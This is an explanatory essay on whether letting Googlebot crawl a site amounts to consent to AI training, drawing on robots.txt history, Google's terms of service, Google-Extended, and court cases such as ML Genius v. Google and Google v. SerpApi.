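# Does letting Google crawl a website permit AI training? Arguments from Google's terms and robots.txt

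## What robots.txt was designed to do, and what happens to a crawled page

Search engines find web pages with crawlers, programs that fetch a page and then follow its links to fetch more. Google's crawler for Search is called Googlebot, and website owners generally let it in because they want people to find their pages. But Google also uses text from the open web to train AI models and to write answers to searches. Owners, AI companies, courts and regulators disagree about whether an owner who lets Googlebot in has also agreed to those uses. Much of the argument rests on Google's terms of service and on robots.txt, a text file at the root of a website that lists the paths crawlers should not fetch.

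Penske Media, the American publisher of Variety, Rolling Stone and The Hollywood Reporter, let Googlebot crawl its sites so that readers would arrive from Search. In May 2024 Google began showing all US users AI Overviews, which are AI-written answers above the ordinary results. A year later it gave them access to AI Mode, which replaces the usual list of results with an AI-written answer. Penske found its reporting in both. In one example it gave a court, AI Mode paraphrased a Hollywood Reporter article on the winners of the MTV Video Music Awards, and Penske argued that people who read the answer had no need to open the article. Penske could have blocked Googlebot, but its pages would then have dropped out of Search.

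Penske sued Google in September 2025, chiefly under antitrust law, and lost. Judge Amit Mehta found that publishers had never struck a "formal bargain" with Google and had "voluntarily acceded" to a price of zero for crawling (Tobitt, 2026, *Penske AI Overviews lawsuit dismissed because 'no formal bargain' struck with Google*). Whether acceding to a crawl also means agreeing to AI training is a separate question, which depends partly on what robots.txt lets a site owner express.

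### From swamped servers to a standard

The early objection to crawlers, then called robots, was that they strained networks and computers around the world. In *Guidelines for Robot Writers* (1993), Martijn Koster, who ran a web server at the British company Nexor, asked people thinking of building a robot whether they were sure they needed one. In February 1994, Koster sent a mailing list of web developers a message, *Important* (1994), proposing a standard by which people who maintained servers could "indicate if they want robots to access their server", and which parts.

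By 30 June most of the robot authors on a second mailing list had agreed on a text, The Web Robots Pages' *A Standard for Robot Exclusion* (1994). It opens with the incidents that prompted it. Some robots had swamped servers with rapid requests or fetched the same files repeatedly. Others had entered endless virtual directories, temporary files, and scripts with side effects, such as voting pages where a robot's visit could count as a vote. Koster (1994), in *ANNOUNCE*, added that an owner might use the file because "you simply don't want to serve robots", so refusing did not require a technical reason. Load remained a problem. Koster (1995), in *Robots in the Web*, reported that a robot had made 170 requests in a row to his site that same week, after which the server, which had run well for weeks, crashed.

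Under the 1994 text, if a site's robots.txt is empty or absent, "all robots will consider themselves welcome". This is the best sentence for anyone who reads silence as permission. According to Koster's 1995 paper, robots at the time counted servers, checked for dead links, mirrored whole sites, and built searchable databases, so an AI company can fairly point out that the welcome never covered search alone. But Koster also asked whether a robot's burden on others was justified, and suggested that a community might accept a robot more readily if the community got the data back. The standard addressed a traffic problem and did not deal with the purposes of crawling.

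For its first 28 years the protocol had no official status. The practical problem, according to Google's *Formalizing the Robots Exclusion Protocol Specification* (2019), was that developers had interpreted the rules somewhat differently. In September 2022 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, published a formal version as RFC 9309. Koster and three Google employees wrote this version, *Robots Exclusion Protocol* (Koster, Illyes and colleagues, 2022), which defines the file's grammar, what a crawler should do when it meets an error, and how long it may rely on a stored copy of the rules.

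In a June draft at the IETF (2022), crawlers were "expected to obey" the rules in robots.txt. In the final text, they are "requested to honor" them, and the next sentence is "These rules are not a form of access authorization." A web server will still send a disallowed page to any program that requests it. Owners who want to block access need a password system or something similar, as Koster and colleagues advise. They add that listing a path in robots.txt makes it easier for strangers to find.

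That sentence is a security warning and would be hard to read as a legal ruling on consent. But it weakens the argument that a missing Disallow line grants rights, because rules that do not authorise access can hardly authorise anything further.

### Reading a short file

Here is a robots.txt file for an imaginary news site.

```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /drafts/

User-agent: Googlebot
Disallow: /archive/
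Allow: /archive/free/

User-agent: ExampleBot
Disallow: /
```

The file has three groups. Each starts with one or more "User-agent" lines, which identify the crawlers that the rules below them apply to. The name on each line is called a product token, and a crawler looks for its own token, ignoring capitalization. The asterisk in the first group is a wildcard that covers every crawler without a group of its own. The rule in that group is a request that those crawlers not fetch any URL whose path begins with /drafts/.

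Googlebot has its own group, so it follows that group and ignores the wildcard one, which some site owners don't expect. The owner of this site probably meant to keep all crawlers out of /drafts/, but Googlebot's group has no rule for /drafts/, and crawlers may fetch any path that no rule matches. To keep Googlebot out, the owner would have to repeat the /drafts/ rule in Googlebot's group.

The two rules in the Googlebot group overlap. An article at /archive/free/flood.html matches both "Disallow: /archive/", whose path is 9 characters long, and "Allow: /archive/free/", whose path is 14. The longest match applies, so Googlebot may fetch the article, whichever line comes first. If an Allow rule and a Disallow rule are equivalent, the crawler should follow the Allow rule. The 1994 format had no Allow line; Koster (1996), in *RFC, draft 1*, mentions adding it. In the last group, "Disallow: /"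 is a request that ExampleBot fetch nothing except robots.txt, because every path begins with a slash.

| Page | Googlebot | ExampleBot | Any other crawler |
|---|---|---|---|
| /news/today.html | may fetch | should not | may fetch |
| /drafts/plan.html | may fetch | should not | should not |
| /archive/2019.html | should not | should not | may fetch |
| /archive/free/flood.html | may fetch | should not | may fetch |

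If a site has no robots.txt, the server answers the crawler's request for the file with an error code between 400 and 499, such as "404 Not Found", and the crawler may fetch anything on the site. A code between 500 and 599 means that the server itself has a problem, and the crawler must then assume that the owner has disallowed everything. If the problem lasts for a long time, such as 30 days, the crawler may treat the file as missing. Crawlers should not normally rely on a stored copy of the file for more than 24 hours, so an owner's edits should take effect within about a day.

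### What the format leaves out

Each rule consists of the word Allow or Disallow and a path. It has no field for a purpose, so an owner cannot write "fetch this page for the search index, but do not train a model on it".

Koster (1996) described an early version of this gap in *Evaluation of the Standard for Robots Exclusion*. He observed that owners were using Disallow both for pages they did not want robots to fetch and for pages they only wanted kept out of an index. His example was a company page that links to its employees' pages. The company may want a robot to follow the links and index the employees' pages without indexing the list itself, but Disallow cannot express that. Koster proposed putting an instruction inside the page instead. By 2004, The Web Robots Pages' *Robots Exclusion* presented such an instruction, the robots META tag, as a second mechanism alongside robots.txt. These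 tags affect what a search engine does with a page, but the crawler has to fetch the page to read them.

Kresser writes in slides for the California Senate that robots.txt lets publishers control whether crawlers scrape their content, "not how their content is used".

Owners can partly get round this by refusing crawlers by name. If a company runs one crawler for search and another for AI training, each with its own product token, the owner can allow the first and refuse the second. Koster and colleagues recommend that a crawler identify its purpose when it contacts a server. They do not require a company to use separate crawlers for separate purposes, and if one crawler collects pages for several purposes, the owner has to accept or refuse all of them together. Google has since added Google-Extended, a product token that covers some AI uses. Cooper (2026) explains in *What the New AI Training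 Opt-Out Really Means* that in October 2026 four large companies announced support for a shared signal against training.

Gary Illyes of Google, who co-wrote RFC 9309, argues in *The case for the Robots Exclusion Protocol* that robots.txt and page-level tags together already give site owners a simple opt-out from AI training as well as from search. He counts over 4 billion hosts that use robots.txt. But he also sketches a "disallow-ai" rule and a "GENAI" category of crawler that companies might add, and the original format has neither. It lets an owner keep a whole crawler out, which works as an opt-out from training only if the owner can do without everything else that the crawler does.

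### One page and its uses

Suppose Googlebot requests /archive/free/flood.html, a report on a local flood. The server sends the page, and Google holds a copy. This step is called crawling, and it is the only step that robots.txt rules govern.

The next stage is indexing, in which Google records the page's words and links in a database that can look up pages by their content. Google keeps this record while the page stays in the index and updates it on later visits. Search display happens when somebody searches for the flood. Google ranks the matching pages and shows a link, a title and a short extract for each. It copies the extract from the article to help the reader decide whether to click.

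To train a model, a company puts the article into a dataset with a very large number of other documents. Software hides words from the model, has it predict them, and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the predictions slightly better. The dataset contains a copy of the article, and the machines that do the training briefly hold copies in memory. The company may keep or delete the dataset afterward, but the slight changes to many of the model's parameters remain. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on a narrower collection, to make it better at a certain style or task. If that collection includes the article, the article is copied and used to adjust the parameters again.

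Training data does not have to come from Googlebot. Google has reported that 12.5% of the training data for LaMDA, one of its earlier language models, came from C4, a filtered version of Common Crawl. Common Crawl is a public copy of much of the web, made by a non-profit organisation. A site that blocked only Googlebot could still have been included in it.

Grounding happens when the model answers a question. If a person asks about the flood, Google's software searches the index, retrieves the report along with other pages, and places their text in the model's input next to the question. The model then produces an answer that draws on that text. JURIST's *US federal judge rules Google must ‘unwind’ exclusive contracts* quotes a description of AI Overviews in these terms, as a language model's summary of search results. Grounding doesn't change the model's parameters, but it needs a fresh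 copy of the text each time, and the answer may include much of the report's content.

An owner who has second thoughts can do something about indexing, display and grounding. Google can delete the page's entry from the index, and then it has nothing to show and nothing to retrieve. A trained model offers no entry to delete. In simplified form, each step of training replaces the parameters θ with

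θ − η·g(θ)

where g(θ) is the gradient, a list of numbers that gives the direction in which the model's error on the current batch of text rises fastest, and η is a small step size. Suppose the flood report is in batch 500. It shifts the parameters slightly. The gradient for batch 501 then starts from the shifted parameters, and so does every gradient after it, so that the report's influence mixes with that of all the later text. Subtracting step 500 at the end would not give the model that Google would have had without the report. The sure way to get that model is to train again from the start with the report left out, which costs about as much as the first time. Researchers have cheaper methods that train a model further in order to suppress particular material, but it is hard to show that such a method has left no trace.

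Models sometimes memorise passages from their training text and, with the right prompt, will reproduce them at length. This is a problem for the website's owner, because a model may still output the site's text even though nobody can locate it inside the model.

### The argument from silence

The case for consent has four premises.

1. The owner could have refused Googlebot in robots.txt.
2. The owner did not refuse it.
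3. An owner who could refuse a crawl and does not do so has agreed to the crawl.
4. An owner who has agreed to the crawl has agreed to what Google goes on to do with the copy, including AI training and AI answers.

If all four conditions hold, the owner agreed to AI training. The second is usually easy to check, because anyone can open a site's robots.txt. But as the /drafts/ mistake shows, the file may allow a crawler the owner meant to keep out.

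A site's administrator can refuse crawlers with two lines in robots.txt. But Koster wrote that people who published on a shared server often could not change the file, and that their administrators were unwilling or unable to help. He called this the standard's most painful operational problem. Somebody who writes on another company's platform today may be in the same position. Owners who control the file can refuse Googlebot, but they would lose their place in Search, so their choice to allow it is weaker evidence of what they want.

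The third premise is supported by the 1994 convention and by three decades in which crawlers treated a robots.txt file that did not block them as permission to crawl. It is fairly strong for a publisher with technical staff but weak for the owner of a small site who has never heard of robots.txt, because people do not normally agree to things by failing to edit a file they do not know about.

Most of the difficulty is in the fourth. An owner who is happy to see a page in a training set and one who would be furious about it may have identical robots.txt files, since the format gives neither of them a way to mention training. Inferring permission for further uses from permission to crawl therefore requires evidence from outside the file, which could be terms the owner accepted, a practice owners knew about at the time, or a separate control they knew about but did not use. Timing also matters,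 because an owner who allowed Googlebot in 2010 could hardly have had AI Overviews in mind, and an owner who objects now cannot remove the page from a model that Google has already trained.

Training could still be lawful if this argument failed completely, because copyright law allows some copying without the owner's consent. Google's lawyers rely on that. Ana Ramalho, senior copyright counsel at Google, told a meeting of the World Intellectual Property Organization that "fair use and text and data mining exceptions allow for model training". Fair use is the American doctrine that permits some copying without permission, and the exceptions are provisions in other countries' laws for the automated analysis of text. In the same speech, Ramalho (2025) presented robots.txt opt-outs as good practice. On that account, Google asks owners for their preference as a courtesy, and the legality of training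 does not depend on their silence. A court could also find training lawful without finding that anyone had agreed to it.

Terms may be unfair even if they are legal and the publisher consents to them. A publisher may knowingly accept bad terms because one search engine sends it most of its readers. Almost all of Penske's search traffic came from Google. Mehta dismissed the suit but, Tobitt reports, wrote that the court was not "unsympathetic to the situation publishers now find themselves in".

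## What Google's own terms say about robots.txt and AI training

Google's terms of service forbid using automated tools on its services in violation of machine-readable instructions on its pages, such as robots.txt files that disallow "crawling, training, or other activities". So Google lists training separately from crawling as something a website can refuse. This counts against the argument that an owner who allowed a crawl also allowed training, though how much depends on whom the terms bind and what they cover.

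### The wording from 2022 to 2026

In terms dated 5 January 2022, before it had a public chatbot, Google (2022) told users that it respected the "standard usage restrictions" in websites' code when building its search index. It therefore required "the same" of people who used its own services.

Google's *Generative AI Additional Terms of Service*, dated 14 March 2023, prohibited people from using its AI services "to develop machine learning models or related technology". Users had to accept these terms as well as the main ones. Four months later, Google changed eight words in its privacy policy to add that it could use public information to train its own chatbot and other services, as Tan reported in *When the terms of service change to make way for AI training*.

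Google introduced the present robots.txt rule on 22 May 2024, according to 9to5Google (2024). The same revision replaced the 2023 ban with a ban on "using AI-generated content from our services to develop machine learning models" (Google, 2024). Biron (2024) explained in *Google integrates its Generative AI Services terms into their standard terms* that the separate AI terms now apply only to business partners with a signed agreement. The new ban is narrower than the old one because it covers only AI output, but it applies to everyone who uses Search, Maps or Gmail.

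Google removed the sentence about respecting website owners' restrictions from the rules of conduct. In a summary of the changes for European and UK users, Google (2024) mentioned that it had moved the rule on abuse into a new section with more examples, but did not mention removing that sentence. Google may simply have been tidying the text, since it made much the same statement about its crawling in a 2026 court filing.

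These terms are still current. *Prohibited Conduct and Acceptable Use*, a page from ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms, shows both rules in a copy from 30 July 2026. ConductAtlas also logged a change in April 2026, but it had switched that day from the Cambodian version of the terms to the American one, and both versions took effect on 22 May 2024 (ConductAtlas, 2026).

Separate terms apply to developers who build software on Google's models. In March 2024, Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* barred them from using the service to develop models that compete with it. By 2 May, Google had also banned trying to extract or replicate the underlying models, and by April 2025 it had extended that ban to the underlying data. The ban on competing models remained in May 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini API Terms of Service*. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) lists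 only one change for June, to which interface Google recommends.

### The argument from Google's own rules

A critic can make a good argument from these texts that, by Google's own standards, a publisher that makes an article available has not agreed to training. Google lets anyone read its results pages for free but does not treat this as permission to train models on them. Its terms list crawling and training as separate activities, either of which a website might disallow. Under the same terms, users may use other people's work that appears in Google's services, such as a newspaper article in Google News, only with the publisher's permission "or as otherwise allowed by law".

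Google can also ask for permission, as it does in the Gemini API terms. These let it use what developers submit to the free version to improve its machine learning, and they treat the paid version differently. Developers can read the terms before they send anything, but site owners receive no such document when Googlebot fetches their pages.

The rule on AI output can lead to odd results. Read literally, it forbids a newspaper from fine-tuning a small model on Google's AI Overviews that summarize the newspaper's own articles.

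This is strong evidence of what Google understood. Since May 2024 at the latest, Google has known that a website might want to allow crawling but refuse training, so it can't easily claim that permission to crawl naturally includes permission to train. But the same evidence can hurt site owners. If owners can use robots.txt to refuse training, Google can ask why an owner who objects didn't. One answer is that the owner would have needed to know the right product token, such as Google-Extended, and what it covers.

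### Who has agreed to the terms

Under the 2022 version of Google's terms, people agreed to the contract by using Google's services. In 2024 Google added the word "access" and explained that the terms apply "whether you use our services, or just access them". ConductAtlas notes that the American version applies whether or not a person has signed in to a Google account.

When Googlebot fetches a page, Google is accessing the owner's website, and the owner is not using or accessing a Google service. The crawl therefore doesn't make the owner a party to Google's terms. Google cannot hold the owner to a licence in those terms, and the owner cannot enforce the robots.txt rule against Google. The 2022 terms also state that they "don't create any legal rights for other people or organisations".

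Nearly every site owner has used Search or Gmail, and many manage their site through a Google account, so they are parties to Google's terms as users of those services. Whether they have given Google any rights over their websites depends on what the licence in those terms covers.

If accessing a service is enough to bind a visitor to its terms, Googlebot's visits might bind Google to the terms of every website it crawls, including those that forbid AI training. But US courts generally look for notice of the terms and some sign of agreement, which are hard to show for a crawler. They also read the wording closely. According to a court filing by SerpApi (2026), a company that Google is suing, a California court in Meta v. Bright Data (2024) rejected Meta's reading of its own terms and found that scraping public data was not "unauthorized". Such arguments might well protect Google, but they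 might also protect someone who scrapes Google.

### Content submitted to Google and content it crawls

The licence in Google's terms applies to "your content", roughly anything a user creates, uploads, submits or shares through a Google service. Google may copy, modify and publish this content worldwide without paying, but only for "operating and improving the services". The 2022 version adds "developing new technologies and services for Google", which the 2024 French version omits. Google could argue that these purposes include training a model. A user might answer that nobody who wrote a restaurant review in 2015 expected that, but Google would at least have a written licence to rely on.

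An article on a publisher's own server differs because the publisher has not put it into a Google service. Under Google's terms, if a user removes content from Google's services, Google stops showing it there, but Search may still find and display the same content on another company's service. This suggests that Google does not rely on the users' licence when it indexes the open web.

Two tools for site owners are borderline cases under the 2022 definition of "your content". Search Console lets owners check how their site performs in Search and submit a sitemap, a file that lists the addresses of their pages. Publisher Center lets news publishers manage how they appear in Google News. The table applies the definition to both tools and to some simpler cases. Individual tools may have additional terms, which take priority if they conflict with the main ones.

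| What the owner does | Does the licence cover the content? |
|---|---|
| Publishes a post on Blogger, Google's blogging service | Yes |
| Writes a review on Google Maps | Yes |
| Submits a sitemap in Search Console | It covers the sitemap file, but probably not the articles listed in it |
| Submits a feed of full articles through Publisher Center | Probably, for the text in the feed |
| Lets Googlebot fetch an article from the owner's server | No |

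An owner who registers a site in Search Console tells Google who runs the site but does not upload it. Only the last row of the table concerns robots.txt, and in that case Google's terms of service do not give it a licence.

The distinction already matters in litigation. Authors and visual artists are suing Google for using their works to train AI models, and in February 2026 Judge Eumi Lee considered whether they could sue as classes. Google's licences for content on its many platforms could complicate a class suit, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google's Vast Copyright Licenses Could Complicate AI Class Suit* (2026), presumably because Google would have licences for some of the works but not others.

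The privacy policy gives Google weaker support than the licence does. Google uses the policy to tell people what it does with data, and a site owner who never read the eight new words did not agree to them by failing to object. Under the French terms of 2024, the policy isn't part of the contract. Tan reports that in February 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission warned companies that changing a privacy policy to scrape old data retroactively could be "unfair or deceptive".

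### Is it a double standard, and does that matter in law?

Google's robots.txt rule applies to "our web pages". A company can set stricter rules for its visitors than the law does without accepting that everyone else may do the same. For example, a museum can forbid visitors to photograph paintings that are out of copyright without conceding that photographing such paintings elsewhere requires permission.

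The 2022 sentence is closer to an admission, because Google was describing how it treats other people's websites. An owner could have quoted it if Google had ignored a Disallow line while building its search index. But Google was writing about search indexing and promised nothing about training.

Inconsistency alone does not create a legal duty. Courts sometimes hold a company to an earlier position, usually because somebody relied on its promise or because it won an earlier case by taking that position. A site owner who wanted to use Google's terms this way would need to find a promise in them, and they contain none about training on crawled pages.

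So the double standard is mainly a question of fairness, and Google has a partial answer to it. US copyright law does not protect text that a machine wrote without a human author, so Google needs a contract to control what people do with AI output, whereas publishers can sue under the copyright in their articles. This explains why Google uses a contract, but not why it wants to stop the training. If training on published text does no harm to the publisher, Google has little reason to forbid others to train on its own text. Google probably does not want to help its competitors, and many publishers do not want to help Google for the same reason. Tan found that many other companies were adding terms against scraping for competing AI while also allowing their own training.

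### ML Genius v. Google

Any website can put a rule like Google's into its own terms. Genius, a site where music fans transcribe song lyrics, had terms that forbade copying, selling or licensing its content for commercial purposes without permission. It noticed that lyrics in Google's information boxes matched its own transcriptions "character-for-character". According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Does That Song Go Again*, Genius concluded that LyricFind, which licensed lyrics to Google, had scraped them from its site.

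Genius sued Google and LyricFind in a New York state court in December 2019, chiefly for breach of contract and unfair competition. The companies had the case moved to federal court and argued that these were really copyright claims. The US Copyright Act preempts, or overrides, state-law claims, such as breach of contract, when they are equivalent to copyright claims. To survive, a state-law claim needs an extra element that makes it different in kind from a complaint about copying.

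Genius pointed to the time and labour it had put into its transcriptions. Judge Margo Brodie rejected this argument and dismissed the case in August 2020. She wrote that the contract claims were "nothing more than claims seeking to enforce the copyright owners' exclusive rights", as quoted by Rock Paper Scissors on a page for LyricFind. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed in 2022, according to Loeb & Loeb's *ML Genius Holdings, LLC v. Google LLC* (2022). The Supreme Court asked the US government for its views and then declined to hear the case, according to the docket at Certpool.

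Google won because the courts found that copyright law preempted Genius's contract claim, so Genius could not use its website's terms to stop the copying. The result did not depend on whether visitors agree to such terms by browsing, and the courts did not find that Genius had consented to the copying.

A newspaper would be in a better position than Genius in one respect, because Genius did not own the lyrics and so had no copyright claim of its own. A newspaper that owns its articles can sue for infringement even if a claim based on its terms fails, and Google would then have to defend the copying.

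Perkins Coie, a law firm, calls the Second Circuit's approach the minority one and notes that the opinion was unpublished, which limits its weight as precedent. Many other courts treat breach of contract as separate from copyright infringement. The best-known example is the Seventh Circuit's decision in ProCD v. Zeidenberg, according to *X Corp. v. Bright Data is the Decision We've Been Waiting For* (2024), a guest post on Eric Goldman's blog. But that post is about another website that failed to enforce its terms. X, formerly Twitter, sued a company that scraped its platform to sell the data, and lost because its claims conflicted with federal copyright law.

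White & Case's *Website terms of service* had warned that a Supreme Court decision upholding the Genius ruling might end contract protection for much online material. The Court declined the case, so the disagreement among courts remains. A publisher whose terms forbid AI training might be able to enforce them in some courts, but can't count on it in New York.

A scraper that broke Google's terms could also argue that copyright law preempts Google's claim, because much of the material on a results page belongs to other people, as the lyrics on Genius did. When Google sued a scraper in 2025, it did not sue for breach of contract.

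### Google v. SerpApi

SerpApi, a company in Austin, Texas, with about 42 employees, sends automated queries to Google and sells the results, mostly to developers who build software on them. In January 2025 Google launched a system called SearchGuard to stop this. SearchGuard sends a short piece of code to an unfamiliar visitor's browser. An ordinary browser runs the code and returns the right information without the person noticing, while automated systems usually fail and receive no results. Google alleged that SerpApi soon got past SearchGuard by disguising its queries as human ones, and by solving the test once and sharing the resulting authorization with other machines.

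Google sued on 19 December 2025 under section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which makes it illegal to break a technical lock on a copyrighted work. On 20 July 2026 Chief Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed all its claims. PPC Land's *Google loses DMCA bid to treat search scraping like DVD piracy* (2026) explains her two reasons.

The first was that many results pages contain nothing that copyright law protects. Google had described its results as compilations of publicly available information that "may contain some copyrighted content" in a Knowledge Panel, the information box beside the results. Where a page has no copyrighted content, SearchGuard doesn't control access to a copyrighted work, so the judge permanently dismissed the claims over those pages.

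Her second reason applied to pages that do show a copyrighted image in a Knowledge Panel. Under the DMCA, a lock must operate "with the authority of the copyright owner". Google had licences to display such images and argued that the licences implied permission to protect them with SearchGuard. But licences to display content "do not by themselves imply licenses to lock it up", as PPC Land's *Google's SerpApi case forces its licensing deals into the open* puts it. Google had given the court no facts about the terms of its licences, so she would not infer that permission.

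Site owners can make a similar point about crawling. Google had permission for one use of somebody else's work and asked the court to infer permission for another, but the court wanted to see the terms first. This is only an analogy, because the judge was applying a statute about locks. Implied copyright licences have their own test, which a US court applied to Google's search engine in Field v. Google.

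Courts do not always require specific permission. Reddit has also sued SerpApi over SearchGuard, and in late July a New York judge let most of its DMCA claims proceed. He held that an owner need not have approved the particular access control, as long as it broadly authorised measures to control access. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026), he distinguished Google's case because Reddit had alleged specific restrictions in its agreement with Google. He also dismissed Reddit's unfair competition and unjust enrichment claims as preempted, much as the courts had done with Genius. Both judges looked to the terms of an agreement to assess authority, but Google has no such agreement with most of the websites it crawls.

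Google filed an amended complaint against SerpApi on 10 August. PPC Land's *SerpApi faces revived Google scraping claims built on Reddit licensing terms* (2026) notes a new line near the start, in which Google states that it crawls the web "in accordance with permissions and instructions that websites convey" and that SerpApi does not. Google is treating its crawling as something done by permission, which fits well with the sentence it dropped from its terms. However, permission given through robots.txt covers only fetching a page.

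The new line also answers a complaint that Google was suing a small company for doing what Google does. MediaPost's *Data Scraper Urges Judge To Throw Out Google Lawsuit* reports that SerpApi had told the court Google built its search engine "by using swarms of bots to scrape the public internet". Masnick (2026), in *Judge Rejects Google's Attempt To DMCA Its Way Out Of Being Scraped*, called the lawsuit "obnoxious" for the same reason. Google has a reasonable reply about the scraping itself, since website owners can refuse Googlebot by name in robots.txt, whereas SerpApi's founder has described using fake browsers that Google takes for normal users. Its reply is weaker on what happens after the copying, because publishers could complain about AI answers, as Google did about SerpApi, that they impose costs on servers and undermine investment in content.

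Google cited four sources to show that copyright owners had authorised SearchGuard: a licence from an unnamed partner with rights to millions of works, a licence from another unnamed content provider, its agreement with Reddit, and its own Privacy Policy. In the policy, Google promises to protect users' uploaded photos and reviews from "unauthorized access", and it argued that SearchGuard was one way of doing so. SerpApi replied that the policy was "nothing but a unilateral notice" and that any permission from users came from the licence in the terms of service.

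On 9 November the judge rejected all four sources, according to Novaknown's *Judge Throws Out Google's Scraping Suit Against SerpApi a Second Time* (2026). According to Schwartz's *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping* (2026), the judge did not rule that SerpApi's scraping was lawful, and she gave Google until 30 November to amend its complaint again or lose the case for good. As of early December there were no news reports of a new complaint.

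Her view of the Privacy Policy is the part of the case most relevant to consent. She was considering whether the policy authorised SearchGuard, not whether it permitted AI training. But if Google cannot treat the policy as permission from users who have accepted it, Google can hardly treat it as permission from site owners who have not.

Google also left out the largest group of copyright owners it deals with, the owners of websites that let Googlebot in. Its results pages are full of titles and extracts from those sites, yet none of the four sources was the permission their owners had given to crawl. According to SerpApi, Google did not try to revive its claims over copyrightable material that it had scraped from other sites. The July ruling had left it little room to do so, and it may have had other tactical reasons. Still, Google badly needed broad authority over those sites' content in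 this case, and it did not claim that letting Googlebot in had given it that authority.

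## The Google-Extended control: what refusing it stops and what it does not

Since September 2023, website owners have been able to refuse some AI uses of their pages while staying in Google Search, by using the Google-Extended product token in robots.txt. Owners can cite this control as proof that Google can separate training from crawling, and Google can cite it as proof that owners had a way to refuse. Both arguments depend on what the control covers, and it does not keep pages out of AI Overviews or AI Mode.

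### From consultation to control

In July 2023, the same month Google widened its privacy policy to cover AI training, its vice-president of trust, Danielle Romain, opened a public discussion about new controls for publishers. *Explaining Google-Extended* (Rijo, 2026) quotes her admitting that Google had developed the existing controls before "new AI and research use cases" came along. Romain did not concede that Google needed anyone's permission. But if the existing controls predated AI uses, site owners who had used them to let Googlebot in were not making a decision about AI.

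In August, OpenAI published the name of its crawler, GPTBot, so that sites could refuse it, and in September Microsoft offered a control for Bing's chatbot. Google announced Google-Extended on 28 September in *An update on web publisher controls*, which presented it as a way for owners to choose whether their sites "help improve Bard and Vertex AI generative APIs", including future models. Bard was Google's chatbot, now called Gemini, and Vertex AI is Google's service for selling its models to developers.

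Search was outside the control from the start. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google-Extended Is The New Google Crawler To Block Bard Or Google AI* quotes a Google spokesperson who told site owners to keep using Googlebot rules and noindex, which keeps a page out of the index, for everything in Search. That included Search Generative Experience, the trial version of AI Overviews. The headline calls Google-Extended a crawler, which is an easy mistake to make.

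Google has significantly reworded its description of Google-Extended twice. In February 2024 it replaced Bard with Gemini and added that the token does not affect a site's inclusion or ranking in Search, as Search Engine Roundtable's *Google-Extended Bot (Token) Does Not Affect Google Search* (2024) noted. Site owners who decided before then did not have that assurance in the documentation.

The second rewording came on 25 April 2025, after feedback from publishers. Until then Google had described the token as a choice about whether a site would "help improve" its products, which an owner might not have recognised as a description of training. The old text also promised that one grounding product, Grounding with Google Search on Vertex AI, would skip pages that refused the token. The new text named two uses:

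- training future Gemini models, both those behind the Gemini app and those sold through Vertex AI
- grounding, in the Gemini app as well as on Vertex AI

Google called this "additional specificity and clarity" and did not indicate that its practice had changed. According to Google's *Changelog* (2026), the company added a separate page about the token on 24 November 2026, three years after the launch, "to better explain what Google-Extended is, what it covers, and how it works".

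### Googlebot still fetches the page

Google consults a site's rules for Google-Extended when it decides what to do with the pages that Googlebot and its other crawlers have fetched. The rules don't change what those crawlers fetch. No crawler is called Google-Extended, so the name never appears in a server's log. Suppose the imaginary news site has this file.

```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /drafts/

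User-agent: Google-Extended
Allow: /archive/
Disallow: /
```

The site has no group for Googlebot, so Googlebot follows the wildcard group and may fetch /news/today.html. The server logs the visit, and Google can index the article and show it in Search. For Gemini, Google follows the Google-Extended group. Only "Disallow: /" matches the article there, so Google should keep it out of Gemini's training data and out of the text that Gemini retrieves when it answers. An article at /archive/2019.html matches both rules, and the longer one, "Allow: /archive/", applies. The owner thus lets Google use the back catalogue for Gemini but not current reporting, which Rijo mentions as one way to use the control.

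In RFC 9309, "Disallow" is a request not to fetch a page, but when applied to Google-Extended it is a request not to use a page that Google may already have fetched. Southern (2026), in *Google's Illyes*, reports on a Google video explaining that the robots.txt standard covers crawling, not how content is used. That is true of the standard, but Google has chosen to treat the Google-Extended token as a rule about use. The control works because Google has promised to honour it, though RFC 9309 does not require it to.

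Owners can't easily check that Google keeps the promise. If GPTBot ignored a refusal, its visits would show up in the server log, but if Google ignored a refusal of Google-Extended, the log would not show it. Google told the World Intellectual Property Organization that robots.txt is transparent because anyone can check whether a given crawler may visit a page. Anyone can see that an owner has refused Google-Extended, but only Google can see what it then does with the page.

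In its list of crawlers, Google describes the Google-Extended token as governing content that Google crawls from the owner's site. Read literally, this does not cover copies that Google obtains from Common Crawl, which supplied some of the training text for LaMDA. Google may filter those copies too, but it does not commit to doing so in the description.

An owner can also refuse Google-Extended by accident. Under the ordinary matching rules, the wildcard group applies to any token without its own group. An owner who blocks all crawlers with "Disallow: /" and makes an exception only for Googlebot therefore also refuses Gemini training.

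### Controls for AI answers inside Search

To keep a page out of AI Overviews and AI Mode, an owner has to use the controls for Search. The older ones limit snippets: nosnippet stops Google showing any extract from a page, data-nosnippet keeps part of the page out of extracts, and max-snippet limits an extract's length. In March 2025 Google added AI Mode to the features nosnippet covers, alongside AI Overviews. According to PPC Land's *Google adds AI Mode to robots meta tag documentation* (2025), nosnippet also prevents Google from using the page's content as a "direct input".

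Using nosnippet also affects the page's ordinary search listing, which keeps its title but loses its extract. This will probably reduce clicks, which is why GSQi's *How to remove content and links from Google AI Overviews* calls nosnippet "a big hammer". Owners could still use it to avoid Google's AI features before 2026, so Search Engine Journal slightly overstates the problem in writing that, until then, they could do so only by leaving Search altogether.

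In June 2026, after the UK's competition regulator had taken up the issue, Google began testing an option with fewer drawbacks. Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* announced a switch in Search Console that removes a site from AI Overviews, AI Mode and the AI Overviews in Discover, Google's feed of suggested articles. Google started with a small group of British owners. It finished the worldwide rollout on 31 August, according to the blog of Something Inc., which sells services to website owners.

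According to Google's *Search generative AI control*, an owner can use the switch to include a site, exclude it, or let one part of it inherit the setting of a larger part. Inclusion is the default. If an owner excludes the site, Google stops linking to it in the AI features and stops using its pages to ground their answers, usually within a few days. Different parts of a site can have different settings. For example, the owner of example.com could exclude the whole domain, register example.com/archive/ as a separate property in Search Console, and include only that.

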